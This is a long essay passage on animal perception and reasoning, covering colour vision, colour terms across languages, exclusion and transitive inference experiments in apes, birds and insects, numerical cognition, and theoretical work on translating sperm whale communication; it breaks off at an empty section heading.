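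People knew about ultraviolet long before they knew that bees could see it. In 1801, the German physicist Johann Wilhelm Ritter put silver chloride, which darkens in light, just beyond the violet end of a spectrum, where he could see no light. It darkened faster there than in the violet. Cameras now make a petal's ultraviolet markings visible to us, but in shades of grey. In the 1950s, the German zoologist Karl Daumer found that bees distinguish a mixture of yellow and ultraviolet from either alone. Biologists call this mixture "bee purple" and can predict which flowers have it, but they don't know how it looks to a bee.

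More receptors do not always give an animal finer colour vision. Some mantis shrimps have twelve kinds of colour receptor. In *A Different Form of Color Vision in Mantis Shrimp* (2014), Hanne Thoen, Justin Marshall and colleagues trained mantis shrimps to choose one wavelength of light for a food reward, then paired it with others. The animals chose well when the two wavelengths were far apart, but began to fail when the gap narrowed to between about 25 and 12 nanometres. People can often tell apart colours that differ by only a few nanometres.

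Human brains compare the signals from different receptors, which makes small differences in colour noticeable. Thoen and colleagues suggest that a mantis shrimp instead scans an object and recognises its colour from the pattern of responses across all twelve receptors, which may be quicker and need less processing. This looks like the kind of economy that Mark et al. had in mind. The mantis shrimp's receptors still respond to differences in wavelength that physicists can measure, so the fact that it makes less use of them than an engineer might expect doesn't show that its colours are illusions.

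Counting the mantis shrimp's color receptors would not have revealed that it distinguishes colors poorly. Likewise, even if we knew what extraterrestrials' sense organs respond to, we would not know which distinctions they could draw, let alone which they could think about.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have never had a particular sense are probably the closest available test of whether someone can understand what another mind perceives. The English philosopher John Locke thought that people who had never seen colour could not understand it. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he tells of a blind man who said that he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

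In a later, more systematic study, *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye* (2019), the American neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The two groups' judgments were indistinguishable for verbs about seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and verbs about light, such as "glow" and "flash". The blind participants distinguished a brief glimpse from a long stare, a steady glow from a sudden flash, and verbs of seeing from verbs of touch.

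Colour is a harder case, because a stare is like a long touch in some ways but nothing in touch is like red. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked people to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to order them by size. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people find an animal's colour easier to describe than its shape or texture. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and where it lives. It is easier to infer from these facts whether an animal has fur than whether it is brown.

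*Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021) distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding it. Kim, Bedny and colleagues first asked sighted people and people blind from birth what colour things usually are. The blind people were less likely to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. The researchers then asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars, and they reasoned in the same way about objects the researchers had made up. The two groups also gave similar explanations, for instance that a sign's colour helps people recognise it.

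So a blind person may not know that stop signs are red but may know why they all need to be the same colour. Locke overestimated how much the concept of colour depends on sight, since blind people can learn what colour is for, what causes it and which things share a colour. These experiments do not test whether a blind person knows what red looks like, and Nagel would say that this knowledge is what is missing.

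Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, use blind people's grasp of verbs of sight as a reason to hope that a translator could render whale messages more precisely than "something about echolocation". The comparison is encouraging but overstates the similarity. Blind people have the same kind of brain as sighted people, who talk to them about colour every day in a shared language and can correct their mistakes, whereas an echolocating animal such as a bat cannot correct our mistakes about sonar.

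### Colour words among the Dani

Languages divide colours differently, even though their speakers have the same kind of eyes. The Dani of western New Guinea had two basic colour words, *mili* for dark and cool colours and *mola* for light and warm ones. The American psychologist Eleanor Rosch, then publishing as Eleanor Heider, wanted to know whether the Dani also remembered colours differently.

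*Basic Color Terms* (1969), by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, compared twenty languages. Speakers disagreed about where one colour ended and another began, but largely agreed on the best examples, such as the reddest red. Eleanor Rosch, who followed up this work, called these examples focal colours. In *Universals in Color Naming and Memory* (1972), she showed Dani speakers a coloured chip for five seconds, waited thirty seconds and asked them to find it among 160 others. Like Americans, they remembered focal colours better than others, even though the Dani had no separate words for them. She also found that Dani speakers learned new colour names faster when the names stood for categories centred on focal colours. Her results persuaded many psychologists that colour categories come from human biology. Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson later used such findings in an argument about ethics.

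John Lucy and Richard Shweder questioned Rosch's memory test in 1979. They argued that the focal chips were easier to tell apart from their neighbours in her array, which would make them easier to find again whatever colour categories people had. Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff later tried to repeat her work with the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic colour words. *Color Categories Are Not Universal* (2000) reported that the Berinmo chose focal chips more often whether or not these were correct, and that the memory advantage for focal chips disappeared once the researchers allowed for this.

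They also compared the boundaries between colour words. English speakers found it easier to tell two colours apart from memory when one was green and the other blue. Berinmo has no separate words for green and blue, and its speakers showed no such advantage. Unlike English speakers, they did better when one colour was *nol*, which covers green, blue and purple, and the other was *wor*, which covers yellow, orange and brown.

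Evidence for a shared biological basis has also grown. Kay and Terry Regier (2003) analysed colour names from 110 languages of non-industrial societies and found that the languages' colour categories clustered around similar points in colour space far more than chance would predict. Alice Skelton, Anna Franklin and colleagues (2017) tested infants four to six months old, who did not yet know any colour words. After seeing one colour repeatedly, the infants looked longer at some new colours than at others, which suggested that they divided hues into five categories, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

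These findings are compatible if human vision makes some divisions easier to draw and a language then strengthens some of them and ignores others. Rosch's original memory result is still in doubt, but people can learn colour categories their language lacks. Roberson and her colleagues taught Berinmo speakers to sort colours into green and blue. The speakers found this harder than sorting them into *nol* and *wor*, but they could learn to do it.

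## Experiments on reasoning in other animals

An animal might get by without modus ponens or any other rule of formal logic, so we need experiments to find out which inferences animals make. In the third century BC, the Stoic logician Chrysippus discussed a dog that chases a rabbit to a place where the road divides into three. The dog sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have worked out that the rabbit must have gone that way, but Chrysippus decided that the dog was doing something simpler.

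Logicians call the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" the disjunctive syllogism. Psychologists who study animals usually call it reasoning by exclusion.

### Two cups and four cups

In 2004, the psychologist Josep Call gave great apes a version of the dog's problem. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, removes the screen, shows the ape that one cup is empty and lets it choose a cup. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, repeated this with 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, and the animals chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials. Some lemurs, dogs, crows and parrots also pass, as do children under two.

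An ape can pass this test without any logic, simply by avoiding a cup it has seen to be empty. Call found some evidence against this explanation. He let apes watch him put apple in one cup and banana in another, then showed them a piece of apple that might have come from the first cup. They went to the banana cup, although they had not seen an empty cup. But Mody and Carey pointed out in 2016 that an ape could also pass by thinking "maybe A, maybe B" and crossing out A when it sees that A is empty. It would then go to B because B is the only option left, without concluding that the food must be there.

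Mody and Carey used four cups. The experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or B and another in C or D, then shows a child that A is empty. B now certainly holds a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. A child who treats each remaining cup as only a possible hiding place has no reason to prefer B. Later researchers added a version in which the experimenter finds the sticker in A and takes it away. B must then be empty, so the child should choose C or D.

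Brian Leahy and Carey later described a further way of choosing without logic. A young child might guess where each sticker is and treat the guesses as facts. If she sees that A is empty, she changes that guess to B, but still "knows" that there is a sticker in, say, C. She then picks B half the time. The children's scores below come from Shalini Gautam and colleagues, and the chimpanzees' from Engelmann and colleagues:

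| | Picks B after seeing A empty | Picks C or D after the reward leaves A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing at random from the other three cups | 33% | 67% |
| One guess per pair, treated as fact | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Disjunctive reasoning without mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Children aged two and a half | 72% | 54% |
| Children aged five | 82% | 98% |
| 13 chimpanzees | 48% | 85% |

The chimpanzees did use the pairing. When the experimenter hid both pieces of food among four cups that formed a single group, the chimpanzees picked the corresponding cup in only 29 per cent of trials. But they showed no special preference for a guaranteed reward. In a three-cup task, with one piece of food in a cup on its own and another in one of the other two cups, 14 chimpanzees chose the lone cup 51 per cent of the time.

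These scores are close to what Leahy and Carey's guesser would get. But Engelmann and colleagues are not sure that chimpanzees are guessers, because in another study chimpanzees preferred one baited cup to a set of six cups that held a single piece of food. The chimpanzees may instead adjust rough probabilities. In a separate study, chimpanzees who had learned that food was not in A or B usually still looked into C before choosing it, unlike Chrysippus's dog, which took the last option without checking it.

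Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon had reported a better result with olive baboons in 2021. They let each baboon search for itself, choosing one of four cups arranged in two pairs and then one of the remaining three. Nine baboons took part, and four passed the preliminary tests. Three of these reliably stayed with the same pair after finding a cup empty. After finding food they should have moved to the other pair, but they did so only as often as expected by chance. In *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?* (2021), Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw objected that the baboons had not understood that only one cup in each pair could contain food. The objection is correct, but the disjunctive syllogism does not require that understanding, since "A or B" and "not A" imply B even if both cups could have held food. A more serious worry is that the baboons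 may just have searched next to the last cup they opened, though that cannot be all they did, since they stayed with the same pair less often after finding food.

They might still have picked up a rule such as "stay after a failure, move after a success". Jones and Call (2025) tested for this in apes in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*. Their first experiment had 19 animals at an English zoo: two orangutans, three gorillas, six chimpanzees and eight bonobos. As a group, the apes changed pairs somewhat more often after food than after an empty cup, though the chimpanzees did not. A five-year-old orangutan performed best. When she searched for herself, she changed pairs in 8 per cent of trials after an empty cup and in 89 per cent after food, and she showed this pattern from the first session.

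In the second experiment, Jones and Call added control trials in which they put both pieces of food in the same pair, so that the right response was the opposite of that in the ordinary trials. The 15 apes, nine from the first experiment and six new chimpanzees from Edinburgh, did no better than chance on the ordinary trials. The Edinburgh chimpanzees moved to the other pair after getting food in only about a quarter of trials, compared with 85 per cent on Ngamba Island. The most promising result therefore did not recur when the control was added, and the results from the two groups of chimpanzees conflict.

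These results do not show that apes cannot reason by exclusion, because the apes may have lost track of where the food went. In the control trials, about a fifth of their first choices went to the pair that the experimenter had never touched. An ape that has lost track of the food cannot work out the right answer, even if it can reason by exclusion. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, had already found a test that demands less memory. A chimpanzee picks one of two cups without seeing inside it. The experimenter shows it what was in the other cup, removes that cup, and offers to swap the chimpanzee's choice for a piece of food half the size. The chimpanzees accepted the smaller piece more often when they had seen food in the removed cup. Avoiding an empty cup cannot explain this, because they had not seen an empty cup when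 the swap was worth making. They must have treated food in the removed cup as evidence that their chosen cup was empty.

### Changing a belief when the evidence changes

People also consider it rational to give up a belief when better evidence comes along. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees do this. They ran five experiments on Ngamba Island, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees. Food was in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee got a clue about one box and chose, then got a clue about the other box and chose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. Chimpanzees who got the strong clue first mostly kept their first choice, while those who got the weak clue first mostly switched. An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched equally often in both cases.

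404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes how the next two experiments tested whether the chimpanzees were using other simple strategies. In one, the experimenters gave a strong clue for one box and a weak clue for another, then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over an empty one, so they had not forgotten the weak clue when they got a better one. In the other experiment, they were not merely counting clues, because they changed their minds more readily when a new clue added information, such as the sound of a second piece of food dropping into the box, than when the experimenter just shook the same box again.

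The last experiment is the most interesting because the new information only removed the reason for the first choice, without favouring the other box. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes this test with 22 animals. Some chimpanzees chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then pulled out a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. Others chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter took out a stone. In the comparison trials, the screen was transparent or the object was a leaf, which could not have made the noise. The chimpanzees switched more often after the picture or the stone. If any inedible object had put them off, the leaf should have had the same effect as the stone.

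The abstract also reports an experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The subjects gave way more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the comparison changes both what the subject knew and what the competitor knew. A chimpanzee that ignored what its competitor knew might still stick to its choice when it had evidence of its own. When the 2025 paper came out, Engelmann and his colleagues were repeating the work with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and children. The Edinburgh chimpanzees' trouble with the cups is a good reason to test other groups of chimpanzees too.

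### Wasps, bees and fish

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor perhaps six or seven million years ago. If both can weigh evidence, they probably inherited the ability from that ancestor. This helps to show how old human reasoning is, but it is little evidence of whether an unrelated species would come to reason in the same way. For that, we need animals that acquired a similar ability independently. Birds are better candidates than apes because their line separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and insects are better still because theirs separated even earlier.

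A parrot has done better than most apes on the cup tasks. Pepperberg and colleagues (2019), in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot*, gave the three- and four-cup tasks to a bird named Griffin, who passed both and outscored five-year-old children. Controls ruled out a habit of choosing the cup next to the empty one. But Griffin was one bird, and he had spent years among people learning to use English words, so his results can't show what parrots do without human contact and training.

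Researchers have compared more species on transitive inference, such as concluding that Alice is taller than Carol because Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol. They train an animal on neighbouring pairs from a series of five items, rewarding it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. Then they offer it B and D, which it has never seen together. A and E would not work as a test, because choosing A was always rewarded and choosing E never was. B and D were each rewarded in one pair and not in the other. An animal that goes only by how often each item was rewarded should have no preference, but one that has put the items in order should choose B.

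In *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps* (2019), Tibbetts, Agudelo and colleagues trained wasps using colours and mild electric shocks. Twenty-six wasps learned all four pairs, and they then preferred B to D. Honeybees had failed a similar test with black-and-white patterns. Both insects have about a million neurons, so brain size does not explain the difference. According to *Paper wasps capable of behavior that resembles logical reasoning* (2019), Tibbetts suspected that the difference had to do with the wasps' social lives. Paper wasps compete for rank, and a wasp may benefit from knowing that she will lose to any wasp that can beat the one that beat her.

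This comparison is complicated because insects that can move freely may soon avoid the bad option, as Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) point out in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*. B and D may then not have had equally good records. To control for this, they strapped bees into small tubes, puffed odours at them and touched their antennae with sugar water. They trained 211 bees in five groups, in different orders, and no group preferred B to D. They suggest that bees may not remember the earlier pairs well enough, since the most recent training had a disproportionate effect. The result strengthens the evidence that bees fail the task, but it does less to explain why wasps succeed. Nobody has yet given wasps and bees the same task under the same conditions.

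Results for cleaner wrasse, a species of fish, also conflict. Hotta, Ueno and colleagues (2020), in *Transitive inference in cleaner wrasses (Labroides dimidiatus)*, reported success with four fish, but Bonin and Bshary (2023), in *In the absence of extensive initial training, cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus fail*, found no success with 19. The earlier fish may have succeeded because they were trained for longer, as the title of the 2023 paper suggests.

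Even a clear preference for B need not come from a deduction. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* presents a model in which an animal estimates each item's position on a scale and adjusts these estimates after every choice, including those for items it can't currently see. It picks B over D because B sits higher on the scale, without having to think that B beats C and C beats D. People may well do the same with Alice and Carol when they picture three women standing in a row. The paper also notes that every vertebrate species tested up to then had shown transitive inference. If so, vertebrates may have inherited the ability from an early fish, in which case crows, rats and humans would not count as separate cases, though the wasps would if their result holds up.

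### Number, Weber's law and zero

Minsky expected aliens to have arithmetic because he thought simple processes lead to counting. Many animals do distinguish larger groups from smaller ones, but they do it in a way that is quite unlike counting. Their judgments follow Weber's law, which the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found in the nineteenth century when he studied how people compare weights. The smallest difference someone can notice is a constant fraction of the amount:

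ΔN / N = k

Suppose that k is 0.2 for some animal. It can only just tell 10 dots from 12, 20 from 24, and 100 from 120. Its ability to tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio, so it cannot tell 100 from 110, although that difference is five times as large as the one between 10 and 12.

In 2016, Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows followed the Weber–Fechner law when judging number. A crow saw between 1 and 30 dots and, after a short delay, had to pick a group with the same number. The larger the number, the wider the crow's errors spread, in the same proportion as in monkeys and in people who do not have time to count. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, so the two groups seem to have evolved a similar solution with different brains, though their common ancestor may already have had a rough sense of quantity.

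It is hard to prove that an animal is responding to the number of dots, because more dots usually cover more area or lie closer together. Researchers therefore vary the dots' size and spacing. Ferrigno (2020) describes an experiment in which monkeys, young children, American adults and Tsimane' adults from the Amazon could sort groups of dots by either number or total area. All of them tended to sort by number, the humans more strongly than the monkeys. Researchers can also have an animal produce a number. In 2024, Diana Liao, Nieder and colleagues reported that three crows had learned to give one to four calls on cue. The sound of the first call partly predicted how many would follow, which suggests that the crows planned the number in advance.

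Zero has no place on a scale of ratios, because repeatedly halving a quantity never reaches zero. So an animal that treats an empty screen as slightly less than one dot must have added something to its sense of ratios. Maximilian Kirschhock, Ditz and Nieder reported in 2021 that two crows learned to match groups of dots and also empty screens. One crow confused zero with one more often than with larger numbers, as one would expect if it placed zero next to one. Cells in the crows' brains that responded most to the empty screen showed the same pattern.

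Scarlett Howard, Adrian Dyer and colleagues made a similar claim for honeybees in 2018. They rewarded bees for flying to whichever of two cards had fewer shapes. When the bees first saw a blank card, they preferred it to cards with shapes, and they chose it more often when the other card had many shapes than when it had one. But a blank card also has the least pattern on it. HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues reported in 2021 that bees trained on the kind of pictures normally used in these experiments had learned cues such as the amount of edge in a picture. A simple computer model that used only these cues could pass several of the standard tests. It is therefore still unclear whether bees have a concept of number, let alone zero.

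The agreement between crows and primates gives Minsky some support, but only for approximate quantity. An animal that relied entirely on an approximate sense of quantity could not tell 100 from 101, and could never learn that 101 is prime and 100 isn't. It would be rather like Lorenz's imaginary being that feels quantity as tension. Humans also have this approximate sense, and with the help of number words and notation they have added the exactness that arithmetic requires.

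### Following evidence and grasping a reason

Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* explains that philosophers distinguish unreflective responsiveness to evidence from thinking about one's reasons. An amoeba that follows a chemical trail towards food responds to evidence in the first sense, but nobody credits it with a reason. The dispute is over whether the chimpanzee that abandons a box when it sees the stone is responding in the same unreflective way or doing something different.

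Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding to reasons reflectively means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that changing one's mind when that reason is undermined is evidence of this awareness. The stone is not evidence for the other box, so the chimpanzee apparently has to remember that it chose the first box because of the noise. Engelmann also finds it hard to explain the chimpanzees' behaviour without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees that they show a complex awareness, but leaves open what they are thinking and suggests that they may think mainly in pictures.

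A sceptic can reply that the chimpanzee needs to think only about boxes and stones, not about its own beliefs. Suppose food is in one of two boxes, and the first box also contains a stone half the time. Either the food or the stone would rattle. Hearing a rattle from the first box raises the probability that it holds the food from a half to two thirds, and seeing the stone brings it back to a half. Any small sign in favour of the other box is then enough to change the chimpanzee's choice. A computer could do this calculation without representing anything as a reason, and so might an ape. Tibbetts is similarly careful about her wasps. She says they seem to use known relationships to work out unknown ones, but HappyNeuron's *Can wasps make deductions?* quotes her as saying she does not claim they used logical deduction.

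Much human reasoning would also fail the sceptic's test. When a woman hears a rattle in her car, finds a loose coin in the door and stops worrying about the engine, she doesn't usually reflect on her beliefs. Nor can we require a reasoner to state the rule it follows, since Carroll's tortoise could state every premise and still not draw the conclusion. But if a passenger is still worried, the woman can show them the coin as a reason not to be. Schleihauf herself thinks that giving and asking for reasons is what makes humans special.

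So the stone may change a chimpanzee's choice just as it would change a person's, without the chimpanzee understanding it as a reason. The neighbour who understands why a family fasts but still has lunch is the reverse case. Researchers could test this by pairing a chimpanzee that has seen the stone with a partner that has only heard the rattle, and having both lose the food if the partner chooses wrongly. If the first chimpanzee fetched the stone and showed it to the partner, but did not do the same with the leaf, it would be much harder to argue that it was thinking only about the boxes.

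## Translating a communication system without a shared language

A chimpanzee that showed its partner the stone would be giving that partner a reason without words. Both would then learn from the food whether the partner had understood. Computer scientists have proved that two parties can accomplish a lot this way without a common language, provided they can tell when they have succeeded. Researchers who record whales have a harder task because they mostly listen to animals that are not trying to explain anything to them.

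### Reaching a goal with a stranger

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine that an extraterrestrial called Alice contacts a human called Bob by radio. Bob wants the answer to a problem that is too hard for him but not for Alice. Neither knows anything about the other's language.

Suppose Bob wants the prime factors of 8,633. (A number he needed help with would have hundreds of digits.) He can't just ask Alice, because he doesn't know how she writes numbers. Instead he goes through all possible computer programs, starting with the shortest, and uses each as an interpreter to turn his question into a signal and her reply into a pair of numbers. Some programs would run forever, so he runs each for a limited time and comes back to it later with more. Most produce nonsense, but whenever one produces two numbers, he multiplies them, and he stops when he gets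 8,633. He then knows that the factors are 89 and 97, without needing to trust Alice or know how she found them.

For some problems, such as who wins a complicated board game with perfect play, no single calculation will confirm the answer. Bob can still check many such answers by asking Alice a series of follow-up questions that would very probably expose a wrong answer. Juba and Sudan proved that he can use this method to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Outside that class he has no reliable check, because whatever strategy he adopts, some Alice would mislead him even though she would help another questioner.

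The proof requires Alice to be helpful, meaning that some questioner with no more computing power than Bob could solve the problem with her help, whatever messages she had received before. The last condition matters because Bob will send her many meaningless messages before he finds a good interpreter, and she could not help him if those messages made her stop responding.

In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2008), Juba and Sudan extended the theory to other goals, such as getting an unfamiliar printer to print. They proved, roughly, that Bob can reach a goal with every helpful Alice if and only if he has his own test that he can pass only by reaching the goal. A computer that cannot see the paper has no such test, but one with a camera could try one command after another until the right page came out. With Oded Goldreich, Juba and Sudan later covered goals that have no end, such as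 keeping the printer working for years, where early failures don't prevent success as long as they eventually stop.

The method is too slow to be practical because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the interpreter Bob needs. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, but more programs of 300 bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Juba and Sudan also showed that, on a standard assumption in computer science, no method that works for every helpful Alice can avoid this kind of slowdown. For instance, Alice might respond only to messages that begin with a password, which Bob would have to guess. People who learn a foreign language by living abroad are much faster because they assume that its speakers are like them in many ways, so they don't consider every possible interpretation.

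Even if Bob succeeds, he may not know what Alice means. One of his programs might print 89 and 97 by luck, whatever she said. Juba and Sudan give a subtler example, in which Alice swaps "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and so on for every such pair. She and Bob could have long conversations that made perfect sense to both. They might expose the mistake by repeating Chien-Shiung Wu's 1956 experiment, which showed that some radioactive nuclei decay in a way that distinguishes left from right. But they would have no reason to do so unless one of their goals depended on the answer. Like Quine's linguist with her two dictionaries, Bob settles for an interpretation that works. Juba and Sudan accept this, and count an exchange as a success if Bob cannot distinguish it from one. Such a success may be only designation without interpretation, because Bob knows which signals get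 him what he wants and need not know anything else about them.

### Translating by eavesdropping

Nobody can yet ask a sperm whale to perform a task, so Goldwasser and colleagues consider a listener who has only recordings. All four work with Project CETI (the Cetacean Translation Initiative), a non-profit that studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. They want to know whether a computer could learn to translate whale communication into English without any examples of whale messages paired with their translations.

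"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines a correct translation as the one that a hypothetical mermaid, fluent in both English and whale, would give. A translator's error is the fraction of whale messages that it translates differently from her. The computer has no access to the mermaid's translations, so it needs another way to tell good translations from bad ones. It uses a prior, which assigns every English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation of something a whale might say.

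A language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, could supply the prior. GPT-3, an early large model, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times as probable as the same sentence with "father". Goldwasser and colleagues also gave it two short messages that both ended with a remark about seeing many sea turtles at the reef. One began with the speaker just back from the reef, the other with the speaker just back from the ocean basin. The two openings were about equally probable, but the whole message about the reef was roughly ten thousand times as probable as the other. A translator that always confused "reef" with "ocean basin" would eventually produce implausible translations, such as one that places sea turtles at the bottom of the ocean. The computer tests different translators on all the recordings and keeps the one whose translations are the most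 plausible taken together.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with three Welsh sentences:

- *Bwytaodd siarc siarc.*
- *Bwytaodd eog bennog.*
- *Bwytaodd siarc eog.*

Suppose a reader who knows no Welsh also has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably correspond. *Siarc* is the only Welsh word that occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English one, so they probably correspond too. Apart from *bwytaodd*, only *eog* occurs with *siarc*, so it should be "salmon", which leaves *bennog* for "herring". These matches are right, except that *bwytaodd* means "ate", and the reader could not have worked out the tense from the sentences.

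### How much common ground a translator needs

The first of two mathematical models generalises the Welsh example. It treats each language as a network of words, with a link from one word to another if the first kind of animal eats the second. Each sentence reports one link. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the error of the most plausible translator is no greater than a constant multiple of

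log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of words in the English network and *r* the number in the whale network. The average number of links per word, *d*, measures how complex the language is, and *m* is the number of whale sentences recorded. The parameter α measures common ground and runs from just above 0 to 1. For each pair of words, the whale network copies the English one with probability α, and otherwise the pair is linked or unlinked at random.

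Suppose that both languages have 1,000 words. If we ignore the constant and use natural logarithms, the part of the bound before the plus sign comes to:

| Common ground (α) | Links per word (*d*) | log *n* / (α²*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 0.28 |

An error can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1.1 guarantees nothing. Halving the common ground makes the language four times as hard to translate, and offsetting this takes four times as many links per word. More recordings reduce only the term after the plus sign. At α = 0.5, that term falls from 0.17 with a million sentences to 0.017 with a hundred million, but the other term stays at 0.28. If sharks eat both salmon and tuna, salmon and tuna both eat herring, and neither has any other links, no number of sentences will show which word means salmon and which means tuna.

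A more complex language is easier to translate because every extra link between words is a clue, as in a crossword where each word crosses many others. The clues have to be in the whales' own language, so in the full version of the theorem, *d* becomes the average number of links per word in the whale network. If whales had only 100 of the 1,000 words, with links just as dense among them, each word would have 10 links instead of 100, and the first part of the bound would be ten times as large.

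The figures in the table show how the bound changes with α and *d*, not how well anyone could translate a real language. The full theorem multiplies the first part by at least 64, so for a language with 1,000 words and 100 links per word it guarantees nothing even when α is 1. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound. To test the bound, Goldwasser and colleagues had a computer try every possible word-for-word translator between invented languages with at most ten words. The best translator did improve with more agreement and with more words. Nine whale words and ten English ones already allow 3,628,800 translators.

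Their other model doesn't use words and links. It assumes only that some things, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in both languages. Let α now be the fraction of texts that are nonsense, and suppose a bad translator gets a fraction ε of messages wrong. Each message then has a chance of about αε of coming out as nonsense, which would expose the translator as bad. The chance that it translates *m* messages without being exposed is about e^(−αε*m*). If there are *K* possible translators, all the bad ones will probably have been exposed once *m* is greater than log *K* / (αε).

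If a translator took a million bits to specify, one text in ten was nonsense, and we accepted errors in one message out of ten, the formula would require about 69 million recorded messages. Modern translation programs take far more than a million bits. The best-known collection of sperm whale recordings contains fewer than nine thousand codas, the whales' short bursts of clicks.

### What the theory assumes

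The proofs assume that the correct translator is one of the candidates, and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. The second assumption is strong because the prior comes from what people have written. If whales said things that no human would expect of a whale, a prior based on human texts might assign a correct translation a lower probability than a wrong one. Goldwasser and colleagues recognise a similar danger, describing two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

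The method also picks a most plausible translation even when there is nothing to translate. If a computer had only recordings of people laughing, it would still find some translator that scored higher than the rest. A low score for that translator would be a warning, but a sufficiently flexible translator could score well by turning almost anything into fluent English.

The mermaid cannot always translate without loss either. Sperm whales navigate and find prey by echolocation, and English has few words for what that involves, so she may have to translate some messages as "(something about echolocation)". Because error is measured against her translation, a computer that wrote the same would have zero error, even though its reader would learn hardly anything. The main theorems also require every whale message to have a different translation, so she could not reuse this placeholder for a different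 message, though an appendix relaxes the requirement. The theory gives reason to think that eavesdropping can work if whales have a rich language and talk about much the same things as we do, but neither condition has been much tested.

### Combinations of clicks

Female sperm whales live with their young in family groups, which belong to larger clans. The whales exchange codas, which are sequences of 3 to 40 clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Clans use different codas even where they share waters, so biologists think codas help whales show which clan they belong to.

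In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024), Sharma, Gero and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales of one clan off Dominica. Earlier researchers had sorted these codas into 21 types, but Sharma and colleagues describe each coda by four features. They found 18 rhythms (patterns of gaps between clicks) and 5 tempos (overall durations). A whale may also slightly lengthen or shorten its codas from one to the next (rubato) or add an extra click at the end (an ornament).

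If whales could combine these freely, counting rubato as rising, falling or absent, there would be 18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540 different codas. Choosing one of 540 conveys about 9 bits of information, compared with about 4.4 bits for one of 21. The whales frequently used at least 143 of the combinations, but did not use all 540.

Some evidence suggests that whales notice these features. When two whales clicked at the same time, the durations of their codas differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that did not overlap. After an ornamented coda, the other whale was also more likely than usual to join in, pause or fall silent.

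Sharma and colleagues compare the features of codas to a phonetic alphabet, a comparison that made headlines. Luke Rendell, a marine biologist who has studied sperm whales for over thirty years, objects to it in *Are we really about to talk to whales?*, published in The Conversation. He finds the results exciting but points out that many animals, including fireflies and wrens, synchronise their displays. He sees no evidence that whales arrange the different tempos in complex sequences like those of human language, and says there is better evidence of complex sequencing in finches. His objection is fair, because the count of 540 codas measures only how much whales could say. Two people walking together also vary their rhythm and tempo, and often fall into step, without communicating anything by it. Sharma and colleagues say that they studied the structure of codas and not their meaning.

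### Vowels or echoes

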